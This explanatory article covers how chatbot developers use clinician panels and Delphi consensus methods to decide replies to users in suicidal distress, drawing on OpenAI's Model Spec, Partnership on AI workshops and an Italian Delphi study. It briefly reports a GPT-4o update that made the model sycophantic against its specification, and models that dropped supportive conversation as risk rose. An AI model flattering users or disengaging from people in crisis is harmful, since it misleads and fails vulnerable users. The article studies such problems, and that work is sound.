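# Expert consensus on how AI systems should respond to mental distress across cultures

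## Why developers ask clinicians how a chatbot should respond

Many people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini bring up despair, delusions or thoughts of suicide. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, 13 percent of people under 18 and 22 percent of those over 18 have turned to chatbots for mental health advice. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT (cited in Bentley et al., 2026). The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the demand partly to loneliness and partly to a shortage of affordable human providers.

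Chatbot developers have to decide in advance how their systems should respond to people in distress. Hardly anyone has tested the possible replies on people in crisis, so developers ask clinicians such as psychiatrists, psychologists and crisis counsellors. The clinicians whose judgments a study collects form a panel. The panel reaches consensus when its answers meet a condition set beforehand, for instance that a certain share of members rate a proposed rule as important.

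### From a written rule to a model's reply

The developer records its decisions in a behaviour specification, a document that states how a model should and should not respond in given situations, and then uses it to train and test the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example. In its October 2025 version, one passage on distress has the highest rank, so neither users nor companies building on the model can override it. It forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm, and requires a supportive, safety-minded reply whenever context strongly suggests danger, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. OpenAI's example of such a message is "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good". A second passage sets defaults for mental health conversations generally. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings and, where appropriate, give crisis resources,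 ideally local ones. It should not diagnose, offer unrealistic reassurance or end the conversation.

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies. When a user in the United States writes that they have let everyone down and might want to die, the approved reply names the feeling, suggests reaching out to a friend, relative or counsellor, and then gives 988, the US crisis line. OpenAI rejects a reply that contains little more than a disclaimer and a hotline number. The correct number is therefore not enough to make a reply acceptable, and somebody had to decide what else it needed.

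Developers have to train a model to follow the rules they publish. In outline, they first train it to imitate example replies that fit the rules. People, or a second model using a list of criteria called a rubric, then rate several of its replies to the same message. Further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely, and tests on new messages show how well the training carried over. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that no single method teaches every kind of behaviour, and that a model can produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations that training did not cover.

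Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests whether models follow its specification. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering the text-only parts of the specification, each with a brief rubric. An automated grader uses the specification and rubric to score each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model they tested, in 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because a trivial lapse of style counts as much as a dangerous answer. Compliance can also fall after an update. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), contrary to OpenAI's specification.

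These tests measure whether a model follows the written rules. A model that followed a bad rule about suicide would get full marks, so developers need another way to judge whether the rule is good.

### Why judgment stands in for trials

Developers could instead test replies as new drugs are tested, in a randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign people in crisis to different replies and record what happened to them. An ethics committee would have trouble approving a trial that gave one group a reply clinicians already believed to be worse. The trial would also have to be very large. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suppose one reply lowered the figure from four in a hundred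 to three, which would be a large effect for a chatbot message. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial would need about 5,300 high-risk people in each group. Researchers would have to follow them all for two years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

Trials that measure short-term outcomes, such as whether people feel calmer or contact a helpline, are more practical, but they can miss harm that appears later. A chatbot may comfort someone in one conversation but, after months of use, replace the friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, a systematic review from June 2026 (Kelly, Franz and colleagues), still lists both short-term and long-term effects on clinical outcomes as matters for future research.

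Chatbots already respond to people in mental distress. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, argue that clinical research takes years to produce recommendations and that companies must sometimes act before those recommendations exist, drawing on case studies, interviews and clinical expertise. They concede that nobody yet knows how well findings from conversations between humans carry over to conversations with AI, which seems to me a serious concession.

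Clinical experience has serious limits as a guide to how a chatbot should respond. A therapist can usually hear a patient's voice, ask about past suicide attempts and arrange to meet again next week, while a chatbot often has only a few typed lines to go on. But without clinicians, a developer's engineers and lawyers would make the same decisions with less relevant experience and no better evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company consulted clinicians on which emergencies to address.

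### What a specification has to settle

Leibowicz and Saltz wrote their essay ahead of a workshop held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups. More than 50 people attended the workshop at OpenAI's New York offices on 5 and 6 March 2026. They included AI company staff, clinicians, researchers, and people who had been through a suicidal crisis or mental illness or had cared for someone who had. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, the primer for the meeting, sets out the points on which the industry had no common answer.

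Developers ask clinicians, among other things, what counts as a sign of risk. Some people say directly that they want to die. Others talk about being a burden or not belonging anywhere, and according to the interpersonal theory of suicide, those two beliefs together can lead to a wish to die. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history. Risk can also rise and fall within one conversation. Some clinicians doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels, because a "low-risk" label can be wrong within hours and a "high-risk" one can lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment.

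Agreeing that someone is at risk does not settle how a chatbot should reply. The primer describes a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues in which four licensed professionals defined five desirable behaviours: acknowledging the risk explicitly, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, giving specific resources, and inviting them to keep talking. Few of the six models in the study consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues applied the same list to an open-source model and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, the opposite of clinical practice. Companies also differed on whether to continue the conversation. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's approach for Gemini in February 2026 was to redirect high-probability cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation,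 while ChatGPT combined hotline details with calming exercises.

Developers also have to decide when and how a chatbot should refer someone to a person. New York law now requires chatbot makers to have protocols that at minimum detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users in crisis to services such as hotlines, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Clinicians use the term "warm handoff" for when one provider connects a patient directly to the next, which a phone number on a screen does not do. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found warm handoffs more effective than electronic referrals. Some people also avoid helplines because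 they fear the police or involuntary hospital treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases directly to human support.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to evaluate their own systems against their own rubrics. An outside evaluator would still need to know what to measure. A test can record whether a reply contained a helpline number, but it can't easily record whether the user called, or was alive and better a year later. Finding out would mean tracking people who expected privacy. Partnership on AI's June 2026 follow-up analysis, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, still lists the evaluation of "outcomes that actually matter" as an open problem, along with users who refuse a handoff because they prefer talking to the AI.

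The organisers chose to work mainly in English and focus on the United States because most of the prominent companies are American and most of the research and resources they could act on at once are in English. Saltz and Leibowicz acknowledge that other populations will need broader linguistic and cultural input. According to World Health Organization figures in their primer, 73 percent of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* adds that regulation and local evidence can be limited in those countries. Partnership on AI names detecting risk across cultures as another unsolved challenge. It will release its guidance in versions from late 2026, with public input and a final text in 2027, according to its *AI & Human Connection*. Until someone adapts such guidance,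 a chatbot available worldwide may apply American defaults to people the experts did not have in mind.

### One message and three defensible replies

The following message is constructed; no real user wrote it.

> I have been thinking too much and my chest burns at night. My family would be better off without me. Please don't tell me to talk to them.

The second sentence closely resembles OpenAI's example of an indirect expression, so a model trained on that specification should treat the message as a possible sign of suicide risk. The first sentence is harder to interpret, because "thinking too much" and a burning chest might indicate worry, acid reflux, a heart complaint, or an idiom of distress. An idiom of distress is a shared way in which people of a culture express suffering, and it need not match a psychiatric diagnosis. The last sentence seems to rule out a piece of advice that the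 approved sample replies contain.

A clinician could reasonably want the chatbot to ask directly: "It sounds as if you feel like a burden to them. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that trains the public to help in a crisis, starts with a similar question. The answer would help distinguish exhaustion from immediate danger, which the message alone does not do. This approach assumes that the user will answer truthfully and not hear the question as an accusation, and that the chatbot will respond well if the answer is yes.

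Another clinician might put a crisis number in the first line, followed by an offer to keep talking. There may be little time, and the user may close the window after one reply, so the most urgent information goes first. But the number has to be right for the user's country, and the line has to be open, in a language the user speaks, and run by people the user would trust. Someone who has not mentioned suicide may also feel dismissed when given the number.

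A third clinician might begin with the family: "I won't tell you to talk to them. What has been happening at home that makes you feel they'd be better off?" Later the chatbot could ask whether any relative, or someone close to the family, feels safe to be around. Saltz and Leibowicz list connection to family as a protective factor, but here it may also be the source of the pain. This approach delays the question about suicide, so it assumes that the danger is not immediate. It also assumes that the user's refusal is not absolute. "Please don't tell me to talk to them" could come from shame, from a wish to spare the family worry, or from fear of them. If there is violence at home, steering the user towards relatives could do harm.

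A physician might object that all three replies ignore the chest pain. The list of five behaviours doesn't settle which reply is best, because each reply covers some items and postpones others, and the list doesn't rank them. One long reply could include everything, but something would still have to come first, and a person in distress may not read to the end. A therapist can choose a reply for one patient and then correct course, but a developer has to write a default for everyone who sends a message like this one. That is a reason to ask many clinicians and to combine their answers with a method such as the Delphi process, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds.

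## How a Delphi process works, step by step

In a Delphi process, researchers send a panel of experts a questionnaire at least twice. Before each repeat, they show the panellists how the group as a whole answered last time. The panellists never meet. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) describes four features that methodologists broadly accept as the core of the method.

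The answers are anonymous, so panellists cannot defer to a well-known professor, and nobody loses face by changing their mind. Panellists answer the questionnaire in several rounds, which gives everyone a set opportunity to reconsider. Between rounds they receive controlled feedback, meaning that the research team decides what they learn about each other's views, usually averages and sometimes comments. The team then calculates a statistical group answer from the final ratings, such as a median or the percentage who rated a rule as important, so panellists don't have to sign a compromise text.

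### From bomb estimates to clinical guidelines

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

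Nobody could check the bomb estimate, and experts can converge on a wrong number. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. His subjects, mostly UCLA students, didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses. After each round they saw the group's median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

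In one experiment, two groups of five took turns discussing some questions face to face and answering others by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion result on 7. Dalkey conceded that this difference alone could be chance, though other experiments also tended to favor the questionnaire. He also tested whether people improve just by reconsidering their answers. When one group answered 20 questions again without feedback, its median got better on nine and worse on nine. A comparison group that received feedback did modestly better, with its median improving on eight and getting worse on five.

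Some of the benefit comes simply from pooling answers. If nobody can tell which expert is best, the median is a safe choice because it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. For example, when the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below it is further off.

A rule for a chatbot, such as "The chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts", combines a factual claim about what helps, which researchers could test in principle, with a judgment about which risks are acceptable. Dalkey recognised that most people see no clear sense in which a value judgment can be accurate, so he proposed three indirect checks: the answers should cluster, they should move closer together after feedback, and similar panels should reach similar judgments. A panel could pass all three checks even if its members shared a mistake.

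RAND also published one of the harshest criticisms of the method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and had at most some value as an informal exercise. Health researchers adopted it anyway, because they often have to give advice before good evidence exists. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies published between January 2018 and April 2021. They excluded another 194 because the reports did not make clear how the researchers had defined consensus, or whether they had run a Delphi process at all.

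In 43 percent of the 287 studies, researchers called their method a "modified" Delphi. The label covers many changes to the original method. Most commonly, researchers write the first statements themselves from existing literature instead of asking panellists for ideas. Some modified versions also bring the panel together for a meeting. A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists can return to an online survey while it is open, see how others have answered so far and change their ratings. In a policy Delphi, researchers first collect a wide range of options, then seek agreement among the people the policy would affect most.

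### Other ways of asking experts

The nominal group technique is one of several alternatives to Delphi for developers who want clinical advice. A small group meets with a facilitator. Members silently write down ideas, take turns reading them out one at a time, discuss them and rank them privately. They can ask a colleague what an idea means, which is difficult with a questionnaire, but they also know who said what. MacFarlane and Zierhut warn that deference and domineering personalities can again influence the group, depending on how well the facilitator runs it.

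The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method is more closely related. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers first review the evidence and write detailed patient scenarios. Between 7 and 15 experts privately rate each scenario from 1 to 9 by how a treatment's benefits compare with its harms, then meet to discuss the results and rate everything again. The organisers do not aim for agreement, and "uncertain" is a legitimate result. The method would suit the example message rather well, because a clinician's answer might change if the user had also mentioned an earlier suicide attempt or violence at home, and researchers could write a scenario for each case. However, the number of scenarios grows quickly, and the experts must set aside a day or two to meet.

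An open workshop, such as the one Partnership on AI held in New York, is good for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but less useful for measuring how many people hold a view. The people who talk most tend to have the most influence, and Dalkey noted that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.

The simplest option is to have clinicians rate a set of chatbot replies once and average the scores. Their judgments stay independent, but a clinician who overlooked something never finds out. If two clinicians score a reply 2 and 5, the ratings don't show whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. An opinion poll also asks people only once, but pollsters usually want a random sample that represents a population. Delphi researchers choose panellists for their knowledge and don't claim that the panel is representative.

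### From draft statements to a published result

Bailey et al. (2024) used a Delphi process to write guidelines for clinicians who use apps and other digital tools with young people at risk of suicide. Before the first vote, they searched research databases and found 1,790 records, 52 of which contained usable recommendations. They took more recommendations from 30 websites and reports, and interviewed 17 professionals and young people. A working group then edited the material so that each statement expressed only one idea, because a panellist who agreed with only half of a statement would have no sensible way to rate it.

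The wording of a statement also affects how useful the panel's agreement is. *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions for youth online chat* (2025) reports a Delphi study on chat services for young people, in which the panel reached consensus on fifteen clinician actions, including "Manage risk", "Validation" and "Give choice". Few clinicians would object to managing risk. A developer training a model needs more specific guidance, such as whether to ask about suicide before or after giving a crisis number, and the same clinicians might well disagree on that.

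Next the researchers recruit a panel. There is no standard definition of an expert and no formula for how many to recruit. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. Schifano and Niederberger advise that researchers may need to invite five to ten times as many people as the panel requires. Bailey et al. recruited two panels, one of 20 academics, clinicians and service managers, and the other of 29 people aged 15 to 25 who had used technology for support with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only about a quarter of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review included patients or others with direct experience of the problem.

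In the first round, panellists rate every statement, most often on a five-point scale. Bailey et al. used the ratings "essential", "important", "unsure/depends", "unimportant" and "should not be included". Panellists can usually add comments and propose statements that the researchers missed, and in this study they added 70.

The researchers then check which statements have already met their condition for consensus. In 81 percent of the reviewed studies, a minimum share of the panel had to endorse a statement, most often 70, 75 or 80 percent. Some researchers also limit how far apart the answers may be, using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lowest and highest answers in the middle half.

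Suppose 20 clinicians rate the statement "The chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts" from 1 to 5. Six choose 5, eight choose 4 and six choose 3, so 70 percent have chosen 4 or 5. The middle half of the answers runs from 3 to 5, so the interquartile range is 2. If the study requires at least 70 percent of ratings to be 4 or 5 and an interquartile range below 2, the statement meets the first requirement but not the second.

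Before the second round, each clinician learns that the median was 4 and perhaps reads some comments. One comment might explain that a direct question helps to tell exhaustion from immediate danger. Two of the twenty clinicians then change their rating from 3 to 4. This raises the share of high ratings to 80 percent, the middle half of the ratings runs from 4 to 5, and the statement passes. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether the comment persuaded the two clinicians or they simply moved towards the majority.

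Feedback has taken different forms since the early studies. In the version Helmer-Hirschberg described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider it. Nearly all the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review gave panellists some summary of the group's answers, but only 46 percent reported also showing them their own previous answer.

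In later rounds, researchers often ask only about statements that are still undecided. Bailey et al. accepted a statement immediately if at least 80 percent of each panel called it essential or important, and dropped it if fewer than 70 percent of each panel did. They sent statements that fell in between back to the panels, along with any on which the two panels differed. After two rounds, they had accepted 188 of 326 statements. They lacked the time and money for a third round and excluded the statements that were still undecided.

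That kind of practical limit is common. Just over half of the studies in the review had three rounds, and 36 percent had two. Some methodologists prefer to continue until the ratings stop changing and only then measure agreement. Ratings can settle while the panel still disagrees, and researchers who stop as soon as a statement reaches its threshold don't learn whether the agreement would have lasted.

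Finally, the researchers publish their results. Ideally, they have defined consensus before seeing any data, but only 36 percent of the reviewed studies reported doing so, and 61 percent did not report when the definition was chosen. The definition can greatly change the result. MacFarlane and Zierhut describe a reanalysis in which Grant and colleagues applied 25 published definitions of consensus to several existing Delphi data sets. Between 0 and 84 percent of the items reached consensus, depending on the definition. Under the ACCORD guideline, which Logullo and colleagues explain item by item, researchers should report these decisions so that readers can judge the result.

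### A Delphi study on risks in chatbot conversations

In 2026, Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues in Padua and Trento published a Delphi study, *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*. They asked experts which signs of distress a mental health chatbot should watch for and what it should do at a minimum when it finds one. They borrowed the ideas of triage and stepped care from health services. Triage sorts people by urgency, without necessarily diagnosing them. Stepped care starts with the least intensive help that is likely to work and moves a person to more intensive help if it doesn't.

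Invitations to an online Delphi, or eDelphi, went to 336 experts in October 2024. Fifty-two took part, and 39 completed both rounds. Clinical psychologists made up 90 percent of the final panel, which also included two physicians and two psychologists who specialised in how people interact with computers. Twenty-five of the 39 (64 percent) had five years or less of professional experience. The published table gives a country for 38 of the 39, of whom 36 (the reported 94.7 percent) were in Italy.

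The researchers drew up a list of 14 risk areas from the literature on triage and on detecting mental illness in text. In the first round, the panellists rated the relevance of each area from 1 to 5, ranked the areas by clinical severity and commented on the wording. In the second round, they saw the group's scores and a summary of the comments, then rated and ranked the revised list. An area stayed on the list if at least 70 percent of the panel rated it 4 or 5 and the interquartile range was below 2, the same conditions as in the illustration above. With 39 panellists, the 70 percent threshold meant at least 28 ratings of 4 or 5.

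Bolpagni and colleagues combined the rankings using the Borda count, which gives an area more points the higher each expert ranks it and then adds up the points. Another rule might have produced a different order.

They measured how similar the individual rankings were with Kendall's W, a number that is 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when every expert gives the same order. If m experts rank n areas, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each area's total of ranks and the average total, then, leaving ties aside,

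W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W was 0.78. With 39 experts and no ties, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.77 between any two experts' rankings, which is high. However, W measures agreement across the whole list, so experts could agree about the top and bottom and still disagree about the order of neighbouring items. It also does not measure whether the ranking is right.

In the second round, each expert also chose the minimum response to each area from a six-step scale. The scale ran from empathetic listening by the chatbot, through steps such as self-help techniques and a suggestion to see a professional, to contact details for emergency crisis services. The most common answer for each area became the recommendation.

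| Priority | Risk area | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) | Emergency contact information |
| 2 | Suicidal intention and suicide attempts | Emergency contact information |
| 3 | Psychotic symptoms | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 4 | Aggression, violence or other harm towards people | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 5 | Isolation and lack of social support | Active, empathetic listening |
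| 6 | Self-harm | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 7 | Eating disorders | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 8 | Bullying | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 9 | Depressive symptoms | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 10 | Anxious symptoms | Evidence-based self-help techniques |
| 11 | Harassment and physical, sexual or psychological abuse | Emergency contact information |
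| 12 | Substance addiction | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 13 | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 14 | Behavioural addictions | Suggest a mental health professional |

Severity alone doesn't easily explain parts of the ranking. Abuse comes eleventh, behind bullying and anxiety, yet it is one of only three areas for which the panel wanted emergency contacts. Suicidal thoughts rank above suicidal intention and attempts, although clinical scales normally treat planning as more serious. Bolpagni and colleagues explain that a chatbot that detects suicidal thoughts may help before they become a plan. That is a good reason to watch for such thoughts, but it concerns where detection is most useful, not how ill the person is. The experts may have been answering slightly different questions when they ranked the areas.

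The responses also required less agreement than the list of areas. An area needed support from 70 percent of the panel, while a response only needed more votes than each of the other five. With 39 experts and six options, eight votes could be enough.

### What the panel changed

In the first round, the panel revised the researchers' list by replacing names of disorders with names of symptoms, so "Depressive disorders" became "Depressive symptoms". A diagnosis requires a clinician to combine many kinds of information, whereas a chatbot has only what the user writes. The new wording is also more practical for developers, since a model can detect expressions of hopelessness without deciding whether the user has a depressive disorder.

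The panel also separated suicidal thoughts from suicidal intention and attempts, because clinicians handle them differently. Both received the same minimum response, though the distinction could still matter for what the chatbot does next. The panel separated bullying from harassment and abuse, where a person's immediate physical safety may be at stake, and the recommended responses differ. It removed sleep disorders as a secondary symptom and proposed five additions, including pathological grief and obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but none of the five remained after the second round.

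The article seems to contradict itself on psychosis. The main text lists "Psychotic symptoms (hallucinations and delusions)" among seven areas that failed in the second round, because experts thought a chatbot could not reliably recognise a distorted sense of reality from text. But the final table ranks psychotic symptoms third.

The likely explanation is that the panel split "Psychosis and schizophrenia" into "Psychotic symptoms" and "Sensory alterations (hallucinations and delusions)" in the first round. Counting the areas suggests that only one of these failed. The original 14 areas became 17 after three splits, 16 without sleep disorders and 21 with the five additions. The final table has 14, so seven were dropped. The article names four besides psychosis: manic symptoms, occupational distress, issues of sexuality and gender identity, and offences against property and institutions. Grief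 and obsessive-compulsive symptoms are also missing from the table, which leaves one psychosis item. It was probably "Sensory alterations", since the words "hallucinations and delusions" belonged to that item.

This would explain the numbers, but hallucinations and delusions are the central symptoms of psychosis, so it is unclear what a chatbot monitoring psychotic symptoms should look for without them. The experts' reason for dropping one item applies equally to the item they kept. A cautious developer would follow the table and have the chatbot suggest seeing a professional when a user appears to be losing touch with reality, but would expect it to miss many cases.

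Bolpagni and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of early-career clinicians, nearly all in Italy, may not reflect practice in countries with different laws and health systems. They suspect that some panellists preferred referral to a human partly because clinicians can see new technology as a challenge to their role. They recruited practitioners and researchers, but no panel of people with lived experience. They did not test whether software can find the 14 areas in real conversations. For example, telling self-harm from a suicide attempt may depend on an intention that the user never writes down. The framework covers only risks that the user brings to the conversation, so it has no category for a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

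The 14 areas provide no way to measure how good a reply is. Two members of the team, Bolpagni and Gabrielli, had already worked on that problem in *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots (CES-LCC)* (2025). They used a two-round eDelphi to build a rating scale for counselling chatbots, with a fixed procedure that combined the panel's scores and comments to decide which items to add, change or drop. In a first practical test, the scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, a high value, which means that answers to its items rose and fell together closely. It does not establish that a reply with a high score helps anyone. Bolpagni and Gabrielli also found that some parts of the scale, including clarity and relevance of responses, still needed adjusting.

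### The example message under the framework

If the chatbot takes the example message's line about the family being better off as a sign of suicidal thoughts, the framework requires it to give emergency contact information immediately. This fits the approach of the clinician who would put a crisis number in the first line. The panel set only a minimum, so the chatbot could also ask directly about suicide or offer to keep talking. The third clinician's reply would not meet the requirement, because it begins with a question about what has been happening at home and leaves the rest for later.

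The system's response depends on how it classifies the message. The user never mentions death. A system that gave most weight to the first sentence, about thinking too much and a burning chest, might detect anxious symptoms. The minimum response would then be a self-help technique, such as a relaxation exercise. If it detected depressive symptoms, it would suggest seeing a professional, and if it detected a lack of social support, it would only have to listen. If the message fits several areas, a developer could reasonably apply the highest of their minimum responses, since anything less would break at least one of the rules.

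The request not to be sent to the family is harder to match to one of the 14 areas. It might point to abuse, for which the panel also chose emergency contacts, but someone in danger at home may need a different service from someone thinking of suicide. The burning chest fits one of the areas only if the chatbot treats it as anxiety. Bolpagni and colleagues want an international panel to repeat the study, partly because people in different societies may express distress differently.

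## What a panel's agreement does and does not show

A developer cannot conclude that a rule is good just because 70 percent of a panel endorses it. Agreement, stability, consensus and correctness are different things. Agreement is how close the panellists' answers are to one another. Stability is how little the answers change from one round to the next. Consensus is the condition the researchers set for treating the panel as having agreed. A rule about distress would be correct if people fared better when a chatbot followed it than when the chatbot did something else.

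Panellists can stop changing their answers while they still disagree. Suppose half of a panel wants the chatbot to ask the writer of the example message about suicide immediately, the other half wants it to ask about the family first, and nobody changes sides in the third round. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, argue that if panellists have good grounds for their different views, it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus.

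Whether a statement reaches consensus also depends on who is on the panel. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026), Nello, Tedone and colleagues randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75 percent of panellists agreed with it. In the first round, before anyone had received feedback, one panel passed 20 statements and the other passed 13. Researchers who had recruited only one of the panels could not have seen this difference.

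Closer agreement doesn't guarantee a more accurate result either. In *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2006) asked 213 general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals in England how appropriate four treatments were for three conditions. The treatments included cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and antidepressants, so the answers could be compared with existing research. Four groups took part in a postal Delphi process, and four nominal groups met to discuss their ratings. The groups that met agreed more closely, but their ratings matched the research evidence no better (odds ratio 1.13, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61, where 1 means no difference).

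### The argument from agreement to correctness

Panel agreement can still be evidence. Jorm (2015), in *Using the Delphi expert consensus method in mental health research*, connects the method to research on the "wisdom of crowds", which examines when the combined judgment of many people is better than that of most individuals. The argument needs four premises:

1. The panellists know something relevant to the question.
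2. Their errors are at least partly independent, so that some of them cancel out.
3. The panel is diverse enough that its members don't all lack the same piece of knowledge.
4. The rule for combining their judgments preserves what they know.

If all of this is true, the panel's answer is more likely to be right than a typical member's, and wide agreement is a reason to believe it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a proposed rule is either right or wrong. Each clinician endorses a right rule with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, which is only slightly better than guessing. Now 28 of 39 clinicians endorse the rule and 11 don't. If they judged independently, the odds that the rule is right rise by a factor of

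(0.6 / 0.4)²⁸⁻¹¹ = 1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985.

Few people would put that much trust in a vote of 28 to 11, because clinicians share teachers, textbooks and professional habits. In the extreme case, the 28 all took their view from one textbook and the 11 from another. The panel then contains only two independent opinions, one for and one against, so the vote does not change the odds.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. If researchers average the ratings of n equally accurate panellists, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, the average is as precise as that of

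n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panellists. With 39 panellists and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.1. Doubling the panel to 78 raises it only to 3.2. Recruiting more people of the same kind therefore helps very little, while recruiting people who make different mistakes can help a lot. The calculation also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If the whole profession leans the wrong way, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the profession's mistake.

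Some experimental evidence supports treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. In RAND's tests with factual questions, groups whose first-round answers varied more also had larger average errors. But people gave those answers before seeing anyone else's. Delphi researchers usually base their conclusions on the last round, although the first is often more informative because panellists who know what the group thinks can agree for reasons unrelated to the facts.

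### Who counts as an expert

Delphi works better when panellists know the subject. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which computing staff and naval personnel estimated figures from inside and outside their own fields. Over successive rounds, their answers became more accurate within their fields and less accurate outside them. People who know little have no good reason to keep their first answer, so they drift towards the average of other uninformed people's answers.

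No one field clearly covers how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal user. Crisis counsellors know how people respond to a direct question about suicide, at least by phone or in person. Researchers know which findings have held up. Someone who has been suicidal may know how it feels to receive a hotline number instead of an answer, and someone from the user's own culture may recognise that "thinking too much" and a burning chest are more than a digestive complaint. But hardly anyone on such a panel has regularly seen how people fared months after different chatbot replies. Setting a rule for how to respond requires some prediction, and Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts are better at assessing how things are now than at predicting how they will change.

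Some researchers recruit several kinds of expert and require each group to agree. Paton, Peprah and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide*, set up three panels in Australia: professional communicators, people working in mental health and suicide prevention, and people with lived experience. They counted carers and people bereaved by suicide as having lived experience, and gave that panel equal footing with the professionals. A statement generally needed support from more than 80 percent of each panel, but the researchers could accept one with more than 70 percent if comments or evidence supported a modified version. After two rounds, the 40 experts had endorsed 70 of 106 statements.

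This arrangement protects people with lived experience from being outvoted by professionals, but they can still disagree with each other. At an earlier roundtable for the same project, people with lived experience gave different and sometimes contradictory views on how to portray suicide and mental illness. The team also removed some statements about specific terms from the survey because the terms needed wider consultation. Panel members had to live in Australia and be able to complete the survey in English. The organisers approached groups that work with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and with people from other cultural and linguistic backgrounds, but someone whose main way of describing despair has no English equivalent would have found it hard to take part.

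Another approach is to choose panelists for their seniority. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) compared six senior experts in strength training with eight less experienced practitioners who would have qualified for an ordinary Delphi panel. The less experienced group's ratings pointed in the same direction as the seniors' 65 percent of the time, but only 38 percent of their justifications were similar. They often wrote something like "depends on the person" without saying what it depended on. Speed and Metwally conclude that including such practitioners could distort the result.

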